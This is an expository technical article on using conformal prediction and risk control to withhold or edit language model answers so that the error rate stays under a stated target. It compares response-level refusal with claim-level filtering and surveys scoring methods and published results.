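# Withholding or editing language model answers under statistical risk guarantees: whole responses versus single sentences

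## The choice between answering, refusing and editing, and what a guarantee means

Language models write fluent answers, but some of the statements in them are false. A developer can add a check that scores how likely each answer is to be correct, then shows, withholds or edits the answer. Conformal methods are statistical procedures that use examples with known outcomes to choose the cut-off score for this check, so that errors reach the user no more often than a rate fixed in advance. They work with any model and any score, but the examples must resemble the questions users will ask, in a precisely defined sense.

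Suppose a user asks for a short account of Marie Curie and a model replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1921." The last date is wrong (it should be 1911), and the rest is true. The system can show the whole answer, including the wrong date. It can refuse, which withholds the true statements as well as the error. Or it can edit the answer and show what remains.

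An edit can delete a whole sentence, delete a single claim, or reword a claim. A claim is one statement that a reader could check on its own. The final sentence contains three claims: that Curie won a second Nobel Prize, that it was for Chemistry, and that the year was 1921. Deleting the sentence removes two true claims along with the false one. Deleting only the false claim leaves "She won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry". Rewording might replace the year with "some years later", which is vaguer but true.

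Response-level intervention means showing or refusing the whole answer. Sentence-level intervention means removing or rewording individual sentences or the claims inside them. Most published sentence-level methods act on claims. Abstention means giving no answer, either because the model declines or because a check withholds what it wrote.

The choice is hard because nothing marks the date as the false part. The system has only imperfect scores, so almost any cut-off lets some false statements through and hides some true ones.

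### Why a model's own caution is not enough

The simplest check relies on the model itself. A developer can instruct it to answer only when it is sure, or give it an explicit way to decline. Some models decline much more often than others.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question had one correct answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain, and each model answered it three times. With the same prompt throughout, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% of responses for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, a model from the same company. The two Gemini models abstained on about 6% of responses, and the three Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%.

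The same study then replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so that abstaining was the only right response. Abstention rose by an average of just 5.05 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for two of the eight models after correction for multiple comparisons. No domain expert checked the benchmark's answer key, and a multiple-choice test with a single prompt differs from ordinary use. Some of the abstention was still useful. Based on the published totals, when the correct option was present, Astra was right on roughly nine in ten of the questions it answered, while Terra, which answered every question, was right on about half. But neither model lets its user set the error rate in advance.

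In other tests, models show the opposite fault and answer when there is nothing to know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models classified bacteria with invented names and could reply "NA". The share of made-up classifications ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unanswerable and underspecified questions. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones, and fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

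Stated confidence is not a safer guide. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) measured six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and found average confidence between 74% and 97%. Their error rates ranged from 3% on one data-extraction task to 80% on a set of open factual questions. These models are small by current standards, so the gap may not be the same for the largest ones.

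Models may guess instead of abstaining partly because of how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks reward guessing, since nine of the ten they examined mark answers right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. Under that scheme, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. They propose stating a penalty for errors, so that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points (3 points when t is 75%), a right one gains 1 and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has a positive expected score exactly when p is greater than t.

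*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether models respond to scoring rules stated in the prompt. It gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but too little. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. Instructions change how cautious a model is but don't set its caution at a known level, which requires an external check.

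### From the reject option to selective prediction

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer predates language models by half a century. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for rejecting inputs in pattern recognition and derived the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based model of the problem. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a refusal, answering is better only when the probability of error is below c, as with the exam penalty above. The rule requires an agreed penalty for errors and the true probability that an answer is right, which developers of language models seldom have.

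El-Yaniv and Wiener, in 2010, put the trade-off in terms of rates. A selective classifier in their sense is a pair of functions: f gives an answer, and g decides whether to show it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried this over to neural networks and measured such a pair by two quantities. The answer rate is the share of questions that get an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers shown. In the Arctic test, with the correct option present, Terra had an answer rate of 100% and a selective risk of about one half; Astra had an answer rate of 37% and a selective risk of roughly one in ten. (Joint risk, the share of all questions that are both answered and answered wrongly, was lower still for Astra, at three or four in a hundred.)

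Much of the literature calls the answer rate "coverage", but in conformal prediction "coverage" means the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the right one. This difference is likely to confuse readers who move between the two.

In practice g is usually a threshold on a score. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the score ranks answers well, the selective risk too. Each threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against answer rate. A developer can only estimate this curve from a finite sample, so a threshold that just meets a 10% risk target on the sample may miss it on new questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore start with a target risk and a confidence parameter, and look for a selection function that meets the target with that confidence. Among the functions that do, they prefer the one that answers the most questions.

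### The calibration set and the conformal quantile

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, uses a counting argument to account for the finite sample. In the commonly used version, split conformal prediction, the developer computes the cut-off from a calibration set of labelled examples. These are kept out of training because a model tends to perform better on examples it has trained on than on new ones.

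For multiple-choice questions, the model gives each option a misfit score, such as one minus the probability it assigns to that option, so a higher score means a worse fit. The developer runs the model on 19 calibration questions and records the correct option's score for each. For a target error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest of those scores, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. On a new question, the system keeps every option whose score is at or below the threshold. An error means the system drops the correct option.

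The number 20 comes from counting the new question together with the 19 old ones. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score only if it lands in 19th or 20th place, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. (Ties can only lower this chance.) The 17th smallest score would be too low, because a new question would exceed it 3 times in 20, even though it accommodates 17 of the 19 calibration questions, or close to 90%.

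"Of the same kind" means that the examples are exchangeable, so reordering the calibration and new examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. If the developer collected the 19 questions last year and users now ask about something else, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in each place, and the 10% figure is no longer justified.

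For n calibration examples and a target error α, the rule takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list of scores. A 10% target needs at least nine examples and a 1% target at least 99. With fewer examples, that position is past the end of the list, so the system has to keep every option.

The counting does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model gives correct options high misfit scores, which raises the threshold, so the system keeps nearly all the options nearly all the time. The error guarantee still holds, but the user learns little.

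Unlike misfit scores, scores for whole answers and claims are usually higher when the answer or claim is more reliable. Flipping the sign turns the 18th smallest misfit into the second lowest reliability score, and the system keeps anything that scores at least that high. Conformal factuality removes low-scoring claims so that, with a stated probability, every remaining claim is correct. It uses the same quantile, but of a different number recorded for each calibration answer.

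### Conformal risk control

Using a quantile suits errors that either happen or do not. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to harms that vary in degree, such as the fraction of an answer's original claims that are false and still shown.

Let λ be the strictness of the check, for instance the reliability threshold, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i when the system runs at that strictness. The losses must never exceed some known bound B, and each must stay level or fall as λ rises. Write R̂(λ) for the average loss over the n calibration examples. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

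(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the strictest available setting if no λ qualifies. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

The second term is the finite-sample correction. The left side equals the sum of the n calibration losses plus B, all divided by n + 1, so the average includes the new example at its worst possible loss. With 19 examples, a loss of 0 or 1 and a 10% target, the calibration losses can total at most 1, which allows one error and again gives the 18th smallest score. The rule allows 9 errors with 99 examples and 99 errors with 999, so the effect of the correction quickly becomes small.

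The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who can also see the new example's loss and chooses the least strict λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The real developer uses B in place of the unseen loss, which leads to the same setting or a stricter one. A stricter setting never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

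That last step fails if the loss can go up as the threshold gets stricter. Counted one way, the Curie answer holds eight claims, one of them false, so a loss defined as the false share of what the user sees starts at 1/8. If a stricter threshold removes four true claims but leaves the false one, the date, the loss rises to 1/4. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the rule can miss its target by almost any amount, up to the bound B. Their repair replaces the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. The repair is valid, but it can force a much stricter threshold when the original loss rises often. A loss that is 1 if any false claim remains and 0 otherwise avoids the problem, because raising the threshold never restores a removed claim.

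The guarantee also requires that the strictest setting meet the target, which a system can always arrange by refusing everything or deleting every claim. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states a second condition, that the model stays fixed while the calibration and new examples vary, so a developer who updates the model has to calibrate again.

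The rule keeps the expected loss close to its target. For independent examples and non-negative losses that vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1). With 1,000 examples and B = 1, this lower bound is about 0.2 percentage points below the target. It does not measure how much true material the system had to hide to reach the target, which depends on the score.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

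The expectation in conformal risk control averages over both the new example and the draw of the calibration set (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A developer, however, usually draws one calibration set and keeps using the threshold it gave.

The 19-question case shows how much that can matter. If draws are independent and there are no ties, the threshold is too loose, with a true error rate above 10%, whenever at most one of the 19 calibration scores falls in the worst tenth of the population. By the binomial formula, the chance of this is 42%. The same calculation shows that about 8% of calibration sets give a threshold with a true error rate above 20%. Other calibration sets give lower error rates, and the average over all possible sets is exactly 10%.

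More calibration data narrows the spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that marks polyps in medical images, with a 10% target for the fraction of polyp area missed. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, part of which was noise from the 781 images they used for checking. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, a little under half of the splits landed above the target.

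Under a high-probability guarantee, the true error rate at the threshold chosen from a single calibration set is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set. A developer who sets δ at 10% accepts up to a 10% chance that the set is misleading and the true error rate exceeds α. Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for this kind of guarantee.

A guarantee that holds with high confidence requires more calibration data than one that holds on average. In the quantile setting, with the largest score as the threshold, nine calibration examples are enough for a 10% error rate on average, but 90% confidence in the same error rate takes 22. When data are plentiful, the high-confidence guarantee still requires a safety margin. The simplest test that Kotte uses adds √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) to the observed error among the m calibration answers that pass the threshold, and accepts the threshold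 only if the total is at most α. For 1,000 such answers and δ at 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the observed error has to be about 6.1% or less to support a 10% target. The correction in conformal risk control at that sample size is about 0.1 points. The difference in scale is real, although the comparison is loose because Kotte bounds selective risk and sharper tests exist.

Someone who recalibrates every week, or runs many separate deployments, will see results close to the average and can reasonably settle for the weaker guarantee, which covers only the average. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year would benefit more from the high-probability guarantee. A buyer can't tell from a method's name which guarantee it offers. Kotte uses "conformal risk control" for procedures with a δ, as do Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional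 Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, although the original rule has none.

Neither form gives a probability for the Curie answer itself. A 10% target is a rate over questions like those in the calibration set, and a system can meet it while getting dates wrong far more often than birthplaces.

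## Scoring how likely a response or a claim is to be wrong

The conformal guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines how much true text the system must remove to meet its target. Mohri and Hashimoto, who introduced conformal factuality in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), tested both extremes, a random score and an "oracle" score computed from the correct labels.

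In this example, five claims come from the Curie answer, and one of them is false. Each of 19 calibration answers also has five claims, one of them false. For each calibration answer, the developer records the false claim's score, or the highest such score if there are several false claims. For a 10% target, the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 recorded scores, and the system keeps only the claims that score above it.

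| Claim | True? | Perfect score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Yes | 1 | 0.31 |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Yes | 1 | 0.94 |
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes | 1 | 0.12 |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Yes | 1 | 0.77 |
| Curie's Chemistry prize came in 1921 | No | 0 | 0.58 |

The perfect score gives every false claim 0, so the threshold is 0 and the system keeps all four true claims. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.9 on average, and the system keeps only the year of birth. A false claim passes a threshold of 0.9 one time in ten, which meets the guarantee, but true claims pass no more often. The system would delete every claim in about 59% of answers.

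Real scores fall between the two, and are often closer to random than developers want. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe them as only weakly correlated with the truth. They trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, and tested it on answers to medical questions. At the same 10% target, the combination kept an average of 39% of claims, compared with 24% for a single score based on repeated samples.

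*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes scores from labels. A label records whether a claim is true, judged for instance by whether a reference text supports it, and the developer needs labels only for the calibration set. The system must compute a score for every new answer, when no label is available.

Only the order of the scores affects which claims survive. Squaring every score in the table would change the threshold but keep the same claims. A model with 97% confidence in every true claim and 95% in every false one is badly overconfident, yet its confidence is a perfect score because a threshold between those two values separates the true claims from the false ones. If its confidence were 95% for every claim, no threshold could separate them.

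### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token as it writes. The average logarithm of these probabilities is a score that needs no extra computation, although the developer must have access to the probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is −0.34, the same as if every token had probability 0.71. The score suits whole responses, and averaging over only the tokens of one claim gives a score for that claim.

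Its weakness is that it depends on wording. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that a model may give the same fact every time and still divide its probability among several ways of phrasing it.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On two sets of factual questions, Kotte found values of 0.58 to 0.62 for two scores based on token probabilities. The same two scores reached 0.79 and 0.82 on a task in which the model had to extract data into a fixed format.

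Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Kotte drew ten samples per question from five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Agreement, usually called self-consistency, was the best score on seven of the eight datasets, with an AUROC of 0.82 and 0.81 on the factual questions. It was much weaker on multiple-choice science questions, at 0.60. This method requires ten extra generations for every question.

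The same idea works for single claims. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five alternative answers to each question. For each alternative, they gave GPT-4 the list of claims from the original answer and asked whether the alternative supported, contradicted or did not mention each one. All five alternatives might support "Curie was born in Warsaw", and two might support "the prize came in 1921". This takes five more generations and five more checking calls, however many claims the answer contains. Many claims tie with so few alternatives, so Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

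Counting agreement requires a rule for when two answers are the same. "1911", "in 1911" and "She won it in 1911" are three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the samples by meaning before it measures their spread. Phillips and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Draw ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, according to a small language model trained for that judgement.
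3. Let pⱼ be the share of samples in group j, and compute H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

If six of the ten samples give 1911, three give 1921 and one gives 1913, H is about 0.90 (with natural logarithms). If all ten agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Low entropy means high reliability, so the developer uses −H as the reliability score. In this form, the score applies to whole responses, and mostly to short ones, because two long answers rarely have exactly the same meaning. Computing it requires ten generations plus the comparisons between them.

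Semantic entropy's performance depends heavily on how answers are grouped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Phillips and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy. Kotte reports 0.52 on the same dataset, but grouped answers only if their text matched exactly, and attributes the low score to that shortcut. The two used different models, so grouping may not explain the whole gap.

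### Stated confidence and entailment

A developer can also ask a model directly how likely a response or a claim is to be true. This takes one more call for each item, or fewer if the model scores all the claims at once. Mohri and Hashimoto got the scores with almost no extra computation by having GPT-4 add a number to each claim while it split the answer into claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) asks several models and gives them a written scale, on which 0.8 to 0.9 means that experts widely accept the claim and 0.4 to 0.6 means that it is debated or only partly supported.

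The wording of the prompt determines what the score measures. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt reserves 0 for very obscure claims, such as the birthdays of little-known people, so the score partly measures how hard a fact is to know. The prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) assigns 1.0 to statements such as "I don't know" because they are not false claims. This fits a guarantee about false claims, but it gives an uninformative reply the same score as an obvious fact.

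Entailment scores measure whether outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia page, supports a claim. They come from a natural language inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The system can compare the claim with the whole reference at once, or compare it with each sentence and combine the results. One cautious rule accepts a claim only if at least one reference sentence supports it and none contradicts it. The method suits single claims best, since a long response may be only partly supported. The models are small, with a few hundred million parameters, but the system needs a reference text that covers the question.

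### How the scorers compare

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, ran the broadest comparison of claim scores. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives reference texts along with the question. Their three datasets were biographies of 601 people with Wikipedia pages as references, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems, and 1,000 real search queries. The scorers were 13 open models from four families, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, and two small entailment models. In the main scorer tests, GPT-5 nano wrote the answers, split them into claims, and labelled each claim true or false.

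Asking a model for a number between 0 and 1 reliably worked better than asking for yes or no. This is expected if scores matter for how they order claims, since a yes-or-no score only sorts claims into two groups and leaves almost no choice of threshold. Averaging five replies also helped consistently but took five times as many calls. Asking the scorer to reason step by step, or to highlight its evidence first, did not reliably help. Giving the scorer the reference text generally let the system keep more true claims.

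The effect of a scorer's size varied by model family. Larger Llama 3 models kept more true claims, size made no consistent difference among SmolLM2 models, and larger Qwen3 models performed worse on the biographies. At a 5% target, answers filtered with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were as sufficient for the question as those filtered with the 32-billion-parameter one on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models as scorers, so the pattern may not extend to them.

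On the biographies, the entailment model that read the whole reference matched or beat the language model scorers. Chen and colleagues say that such models need less than a hundredth of the computation, but the ratio depends on the scorer. By their estimates for 2,000 tokens, the entailment model that uses the least computation needs about 1/29 as much as gpt-oss-20b and 1/67 as much as Qwen3-8B. The same arithmetic gives less than 1/250 for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its 32.8 billion parameters for every token. Averaging several replies would widen each gap. Even a 29-fold reduction is large for a step that the system may repeat for every claim.

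On the mathematics problems, however, stated confidence kept more true claims than entailment did, probably because a Wikipedia page states the facts of a person's life directly, while background notes on algebra rarely contain the specific steps in a solution. An earlier comparison, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, also favoured stated confidence with a reference, although entailment let through the fewest false claims when researchers inserted invented ones.

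Two features of Chen and colleagues' design favour entailment. They assumed retrieval always finds a text sufficient to answer the question, which a deployed system can't count on. For the biographies, they also defined a true claim as one the reference supports, which is very nearly what an entailment model measures. The labels are also noisy, so small differences between scorers mean little. On 200 claims, GPT-5 nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time.

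### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement and entropy measure how consistent a model's answers are, but a model can be consistently wrong. Phillips and colleagues tested how much this matters for a system that can refuse to answer. They used four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 1,000 questions each: TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and a harder medical set on which the models were right 17% to 23% of the time.

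They compared semantic entropy and two cheaper relatives with a correctness probe. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it starts to write, and predicts whether the answer will be right. It needs labelled training questions and access to the model's internals, but no repeated samples, and a system could use it to refuse before generating anything. They also trained a combination of the probe with each entropy score. The AUROC values on TriviaQA were:

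| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Qwen3 had a respectable AUROC of 0.84, but many of its answers had an entropy of exactly zero, and no entropy threshold can separate the right answers in this group from the wrong ones. Suppose 40 answers in 100 have zero entropy and 6 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that allows any answers then has a selective risk of 15%, so a valid method with a 10% target has to refuse every question. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor on the error rate for Ministral on BioASQ, where entropy scores could not reduce it to 15% at a useful answer rate, though adding the probe lowered the floor.

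The evidence that entropy alone is insufficient is stronger than the evidence that adding the probe helps. Phillips and colleagues measured the average gap between the target and achieved error rates, for targets from 5% to 30%. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy narrowed the gap for Gemma and Ministral but widened it for Llama and Qwen3. Gemma's gap on TriviaQA fell from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points, while Qwen3's on BioASQ rose from 19.7 to 38.9. Individual figures are uncertain because each test set had only about 150 questions and the measure penalises a system that refuses everything. The thresholds also lacked a conformal correction. Whether larger models or longer answers show the same pattern is still unknown.

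Every score that relies on the model alone can miss an error that the model makes confidently and consistently. If a model has wrongly learned that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1921, it may give that date a high token probability, repeat it in all ten samples and report high confidence in it. Drawing a hundred samples would only measure the same mistaken certainty more precisely. Asking other models helps if they have not learned the same error. An entailment check can catch the error if the reference is right, and a probe can catch it if the labelled examples trained it to recognise such cases.

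A conformal threshold still meets its target, because repeated errors also occur in the calibration set, but it removes more true text to do so. Suppose the score is the number of samples, out of five, that support a claim. If more than about one calibration answer in ten contains a false claim that all five samples support, a 10% target raises the threshold to the maximum score. No claim can score above that, so the system deletes every claim unless it has a way to break ties.

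## Refusing whole responses

A system that can only show or refuse an answer needs one score per answer. It shows the answer if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise replies with something like "I don't know". The right threshold depends on which of two error rates the developer wants to limit.

Suppose users ask 100 questions. The system answers 20 of them, and 8 of those answers are wrong. The joint risk is 8%, because 8 of the 100 questions received a wrong answer. The selective risk is 40%, because 8 of the 20 answers were wrong. An operator who counts complaints per thousand questions cares about joint risk, while a user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know the selective risk.

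Joint risk equals the answer rate times the selective risk, here 0.2 × 40% = 8%. It therefore never exceeds selective risk, so a system that keeps selective risk under 10% also keeps joint risk under 10%. However, a low joint risk does not guarantee a low selective risk. A model that is wrong half the time can meet a joint target of 10% without a useful score by answering a random fifth of its questions, but half of the answers it shows are still wrong.

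### Why selective risk is harder to control

Conformal risk control requires that no example's loss rises as the threshold tightens. Joint risk satisfies this because a question has a loss of 1 if the system shows a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and a stricter threshold can only replace answers with refusals.

A stricter threshold can raise selective risk because it also reduces the number of answers shown, which is the denominator. Suppose the system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 wrong, and a stricter threshold leaves 10 answers, 5 of them wrong. Joint risk falls from 8% to 5%, but selective risk rises from 40% to 50%. Selective risk rises whenever the newly withheld answers are more accurate, on average, than the answers still shown.

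Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, prove that the true selective risk never rises with the threshold if the score is perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right exactly 80% of the time. The same holds if a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, but real scores don't guarantee even that. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's method may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target, because its binary search relies on risk moving in one direction.

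### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control joint risk, which lets them use conformal risk control unchanged. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a main answer, always choosing the most likely token, and ten more answers with some randomness.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten agree with the main answer, given the question. That count is the score.
3. For each calibration question, the developer records the score and whether the main answer matches a reference answer.
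4. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers shown, plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most α.

If the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, the joint risk is at most α on average over calibration sets.

A test of this method used Gemini Pro on 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, many of which drew long answers. The target joint risk was 10%, with 3,200 puzzles used for calibration. The system refused 11.7% of questions with a joint risk of 8.2% when it used a smoothed version of the agreement count, and 21.9% with a joint risk of 8.4% when it used the log-probability of the answer. The two kinds of score did about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

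Dividing those joint risks by the answer rates gives selective risks of about 9.3% and 10.8%. The log-probability system met its target even though more than a tenth of the answers it showed were wrong. Joint and selective risk are close here because there were so few refusals, but the gap grows quickly on harder questions.

Two features of the experiment limit what it proves. An automatic grader decided which answers were correct, and it made 4 mistakes on 100 puzzles that the researchers checked by hand. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, so a measured rate of 8.2% could mean a true rate above the target. Some of their results for high-probability versions of the method are also hard to explain. With ten calibration examples and no errors, a 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 26%, so a system with a 10% target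 should refuse everything. But one such version had an average joint risk of 8.1% at that sample size. The results for large calibration sets don't have this problem.

By Markov's inequality, the true joint risk for a single calibration set exceeds α/δ with probability at most δ. When α and δ are both 10%, this guarantees only that the risk is probably below 100%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tighten the bound by splitting the calibration data into parts (three for this δ), computing a threshold from each, and keeping the strictest. The joint risk is then below about 27% with 90% confidence, which is still too loose for most purposes. A developer who needs high confidence does better with a method that tests for it directly.

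### Entailment as the test of correctness

All these methods need calibration answers labelled right or wrong, and free text is awkward to label. Suppose the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies". A model that names the actor as Tom Felton is right, but comparing the two strings would mark it wrong. Lee and colleagues instead count an answer as correct if it entails the reference, meaning that if the answer is true, the reference must be true too.

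The method uses questions with reference answers, drawn independently from one population, and human entailment labels for some of the answers. It bounds selective risk with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. Human labels are expensive, so an entailment model labels the remaining answers. The developer uses the human labels to choose a conformal cut-off for that model, which limits how often it accepts a wrong answer as right, and the final bound allows for those mistakes. If no threshold for answering meets the target risk, the algorithm returns the lowest bound it can reach.

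With a 25% target and δ at 2%, the system answered 73.3% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and 31.7% using Alpaca-7B, both now several years old. A version that used only human labels answered 75.4% and 29.6% respectively, but needed a third more of these labels. When correctness was judged by exact string matching, the corresponding algorithm could not certify the 25% target for either model.

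Lee and colleagues report error rates of 15.9% and 6.9% for the two systems. These are surprisingly low for a method that tries to answer as many questions as the target allows. Dividing each error rate by that system's answer rate gives about 22%, just under the target. The reported figures may therefore be joint risks, although the paper defines them as selective risks. Both systems meet the target in either case.

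### Upper confidence bounds and the order of testing

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure for the same kind of guarantee. The input is a score and a right-or-wrong label for each calibration question, with the questions again drawn independently. For a given threshold, the developer counts the calibration answers that pass (m) and how many of those are wrong (w). The developer then computes an upper confidence bound on the true selective risk and accepts the threshold if the bound is at most α.

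By default, COIN uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate at which a sample would still have probability δ of containing w or fewer errors. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound that is easier to compute. It adds the margin from Kotte's simplest test, √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), to the observed error rate.

With δ = 0.1 and an observed error of 4%, the Hoeffding bound is 0.04 + √(2.996/400), or about 12.7%, for 200 answered calibration examples and about 9.0% for 600. A developer with a 10% target would have to reject the threshold with 200 examples but could accept it with 600. The Clopper–Pearson bounds are about 6.4% and 5.2%, so a developer who used them could accept the threshold in both cases. Only answered examples count towards m, so at an answer rate of 20%, 600 answered examples require 3,000 labelled questions.

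Wang, Duan and colleagues tested COIN with five language models on two question sets and five vision-language models on a third set. They report that COIN held the error rate to its target and kept more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares every new question with the whole calibration set.

Either bound covers one threshold that the developer fixed in advance. If a developer tries 200 thresholds and keeps the best one, each threshold with a true risk just above the target may pass with probability up to δ, and the probability that at least one of them passes can be much higher than δ.

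The standard remedy is to test thresholds from strict to lenient and stop at the first failure. To choose any threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the target, the scan must accept the earliest such threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds however many thresholds the scan includes. It also holds if risk doesn't fall as the threshold rises, provided the order doesn't depend on the labels.

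The following invented example uses Clopper–Pearson bounds with δ = 0.1 and a 10% target.

| Threshold | Calibration answers shown | Wrong | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 3.8% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 200 | 8 | 6.4% | Pass |
| 0.7 | 300 | 27 | 11.5% | Fail, stop |
| 0.6 | 400 | 30 | 9.5% | Not tested |

The system uses a threshold of 0.8. At 0.6, it would show twice as many answers with a bound still below 10%, but the scan stops before reaching 0.6. Wang, Duan and colleagues describe choosing the most lenient threshold that passes, which would be 0.6 here. The stopping argument supports that choice only if every stricter threshold has also passed.

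The scan also has to start at a threshold that leaves enough answered examples. With the Hoeffding bound and a 10% target, no threshold with fewer than 150 answered examples can pass, even if every answer is right. If the scan starts at the strictest threshold and that leaves only 50, it ends at the first step and the system refuses every question.

### Replacing the ratio with a sum

Confidence bounds are conservative because they must hold for nearly every calibration set. *LEC* (2025) aims instead for a guarantee that holds on average, and rewrites selective risk to get it. Each correct answer shown scores −α, each wrong answer shown scores 1 − α, and each refusal scores 0. If the system answers anything, selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected score is zero or less. In the opening example with a 10% target, 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones give a total of 8 × 0.9 − 12 ×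 0.1 = 6, so the system is far from meeting the target.

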